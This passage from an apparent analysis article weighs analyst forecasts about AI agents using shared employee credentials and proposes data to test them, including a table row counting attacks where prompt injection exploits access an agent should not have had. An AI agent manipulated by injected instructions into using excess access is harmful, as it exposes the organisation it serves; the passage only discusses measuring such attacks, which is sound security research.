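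The sceptics tend to object to analyst forecasts in general. Tech Monitor interviewed several heads of IT. Greg Morley of United Living said predictions "tend towards the aspirational" and suit organisations with large budgets. He said he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms got right and wrong. Shaun Le Geyt of the charity Parkinson's UK called Gartner a "massive selling machine". Neither commented on credential sharing, and a firm's forecasts could still be right even if it has a commercial motive.

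Clients may care more about whether a forecast is useful than whether it is accurate. University of Edinburgh Business School's *Background writing on industry analysts* describes research in which analysts and their clients judged predictions partly by their usefulness. A security chief could use the 90% figure to get money for a sensible project even if the true figure turned out to be 50%, but it would mislead her if she used it to decide how much to spend.

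### What data would settle them

Researchers could score all three forecasts if they fixed the definitions now and started collecting data well before the deadlines.

| Forecast | Data to collect | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Rework, end of 2028 | What a fixed group of organisations that shared credentials in January 2026 spends on undoing it, and why | 90% spend more than an agreed share of their security budget, for security or compliance reasons |
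| Attacks, end of 2029 | Every confirmed attack on an agent since October 2025, with the attacker's method and the access the agent needed for its task | More than half use prompt injection to exploit access the agent should not have had |
| Fraud, end of 2028 | Takeovers and first-party fraud per 1,000 accounts in 2025 and 2028, at companies that allow sharing and companies that don't | Both rates triple at 90% of the companies that allow it, and rise much less at the others |

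The last condition in the fraud row goes beyond AuthMind's wording, but without it the result wouldn't show that credential sharing was the cause. "By 2028" could also mean the start of that year, but the table uses the later date to allow more time for Gartner's forecast to come true.

The rework data would be the easiest to get, because a survey firm could ask the same organisations the same questions each year. A result from the end of 2027 would give the kind of early indication that Gartner used to provide. If only a third of those organisations had spent anything on rework by then, the share would be very unlikely to reach 90% a year later.

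The attack data would have a bias that is hard to remove. A company whose agents have their own identities can usually see that someone attacked an agent. If the agent used an employee's login, investigators may record the attack as an ordinary theft of that employee's account. The companies that share the most credentials would then report the fewest attacks on agents.
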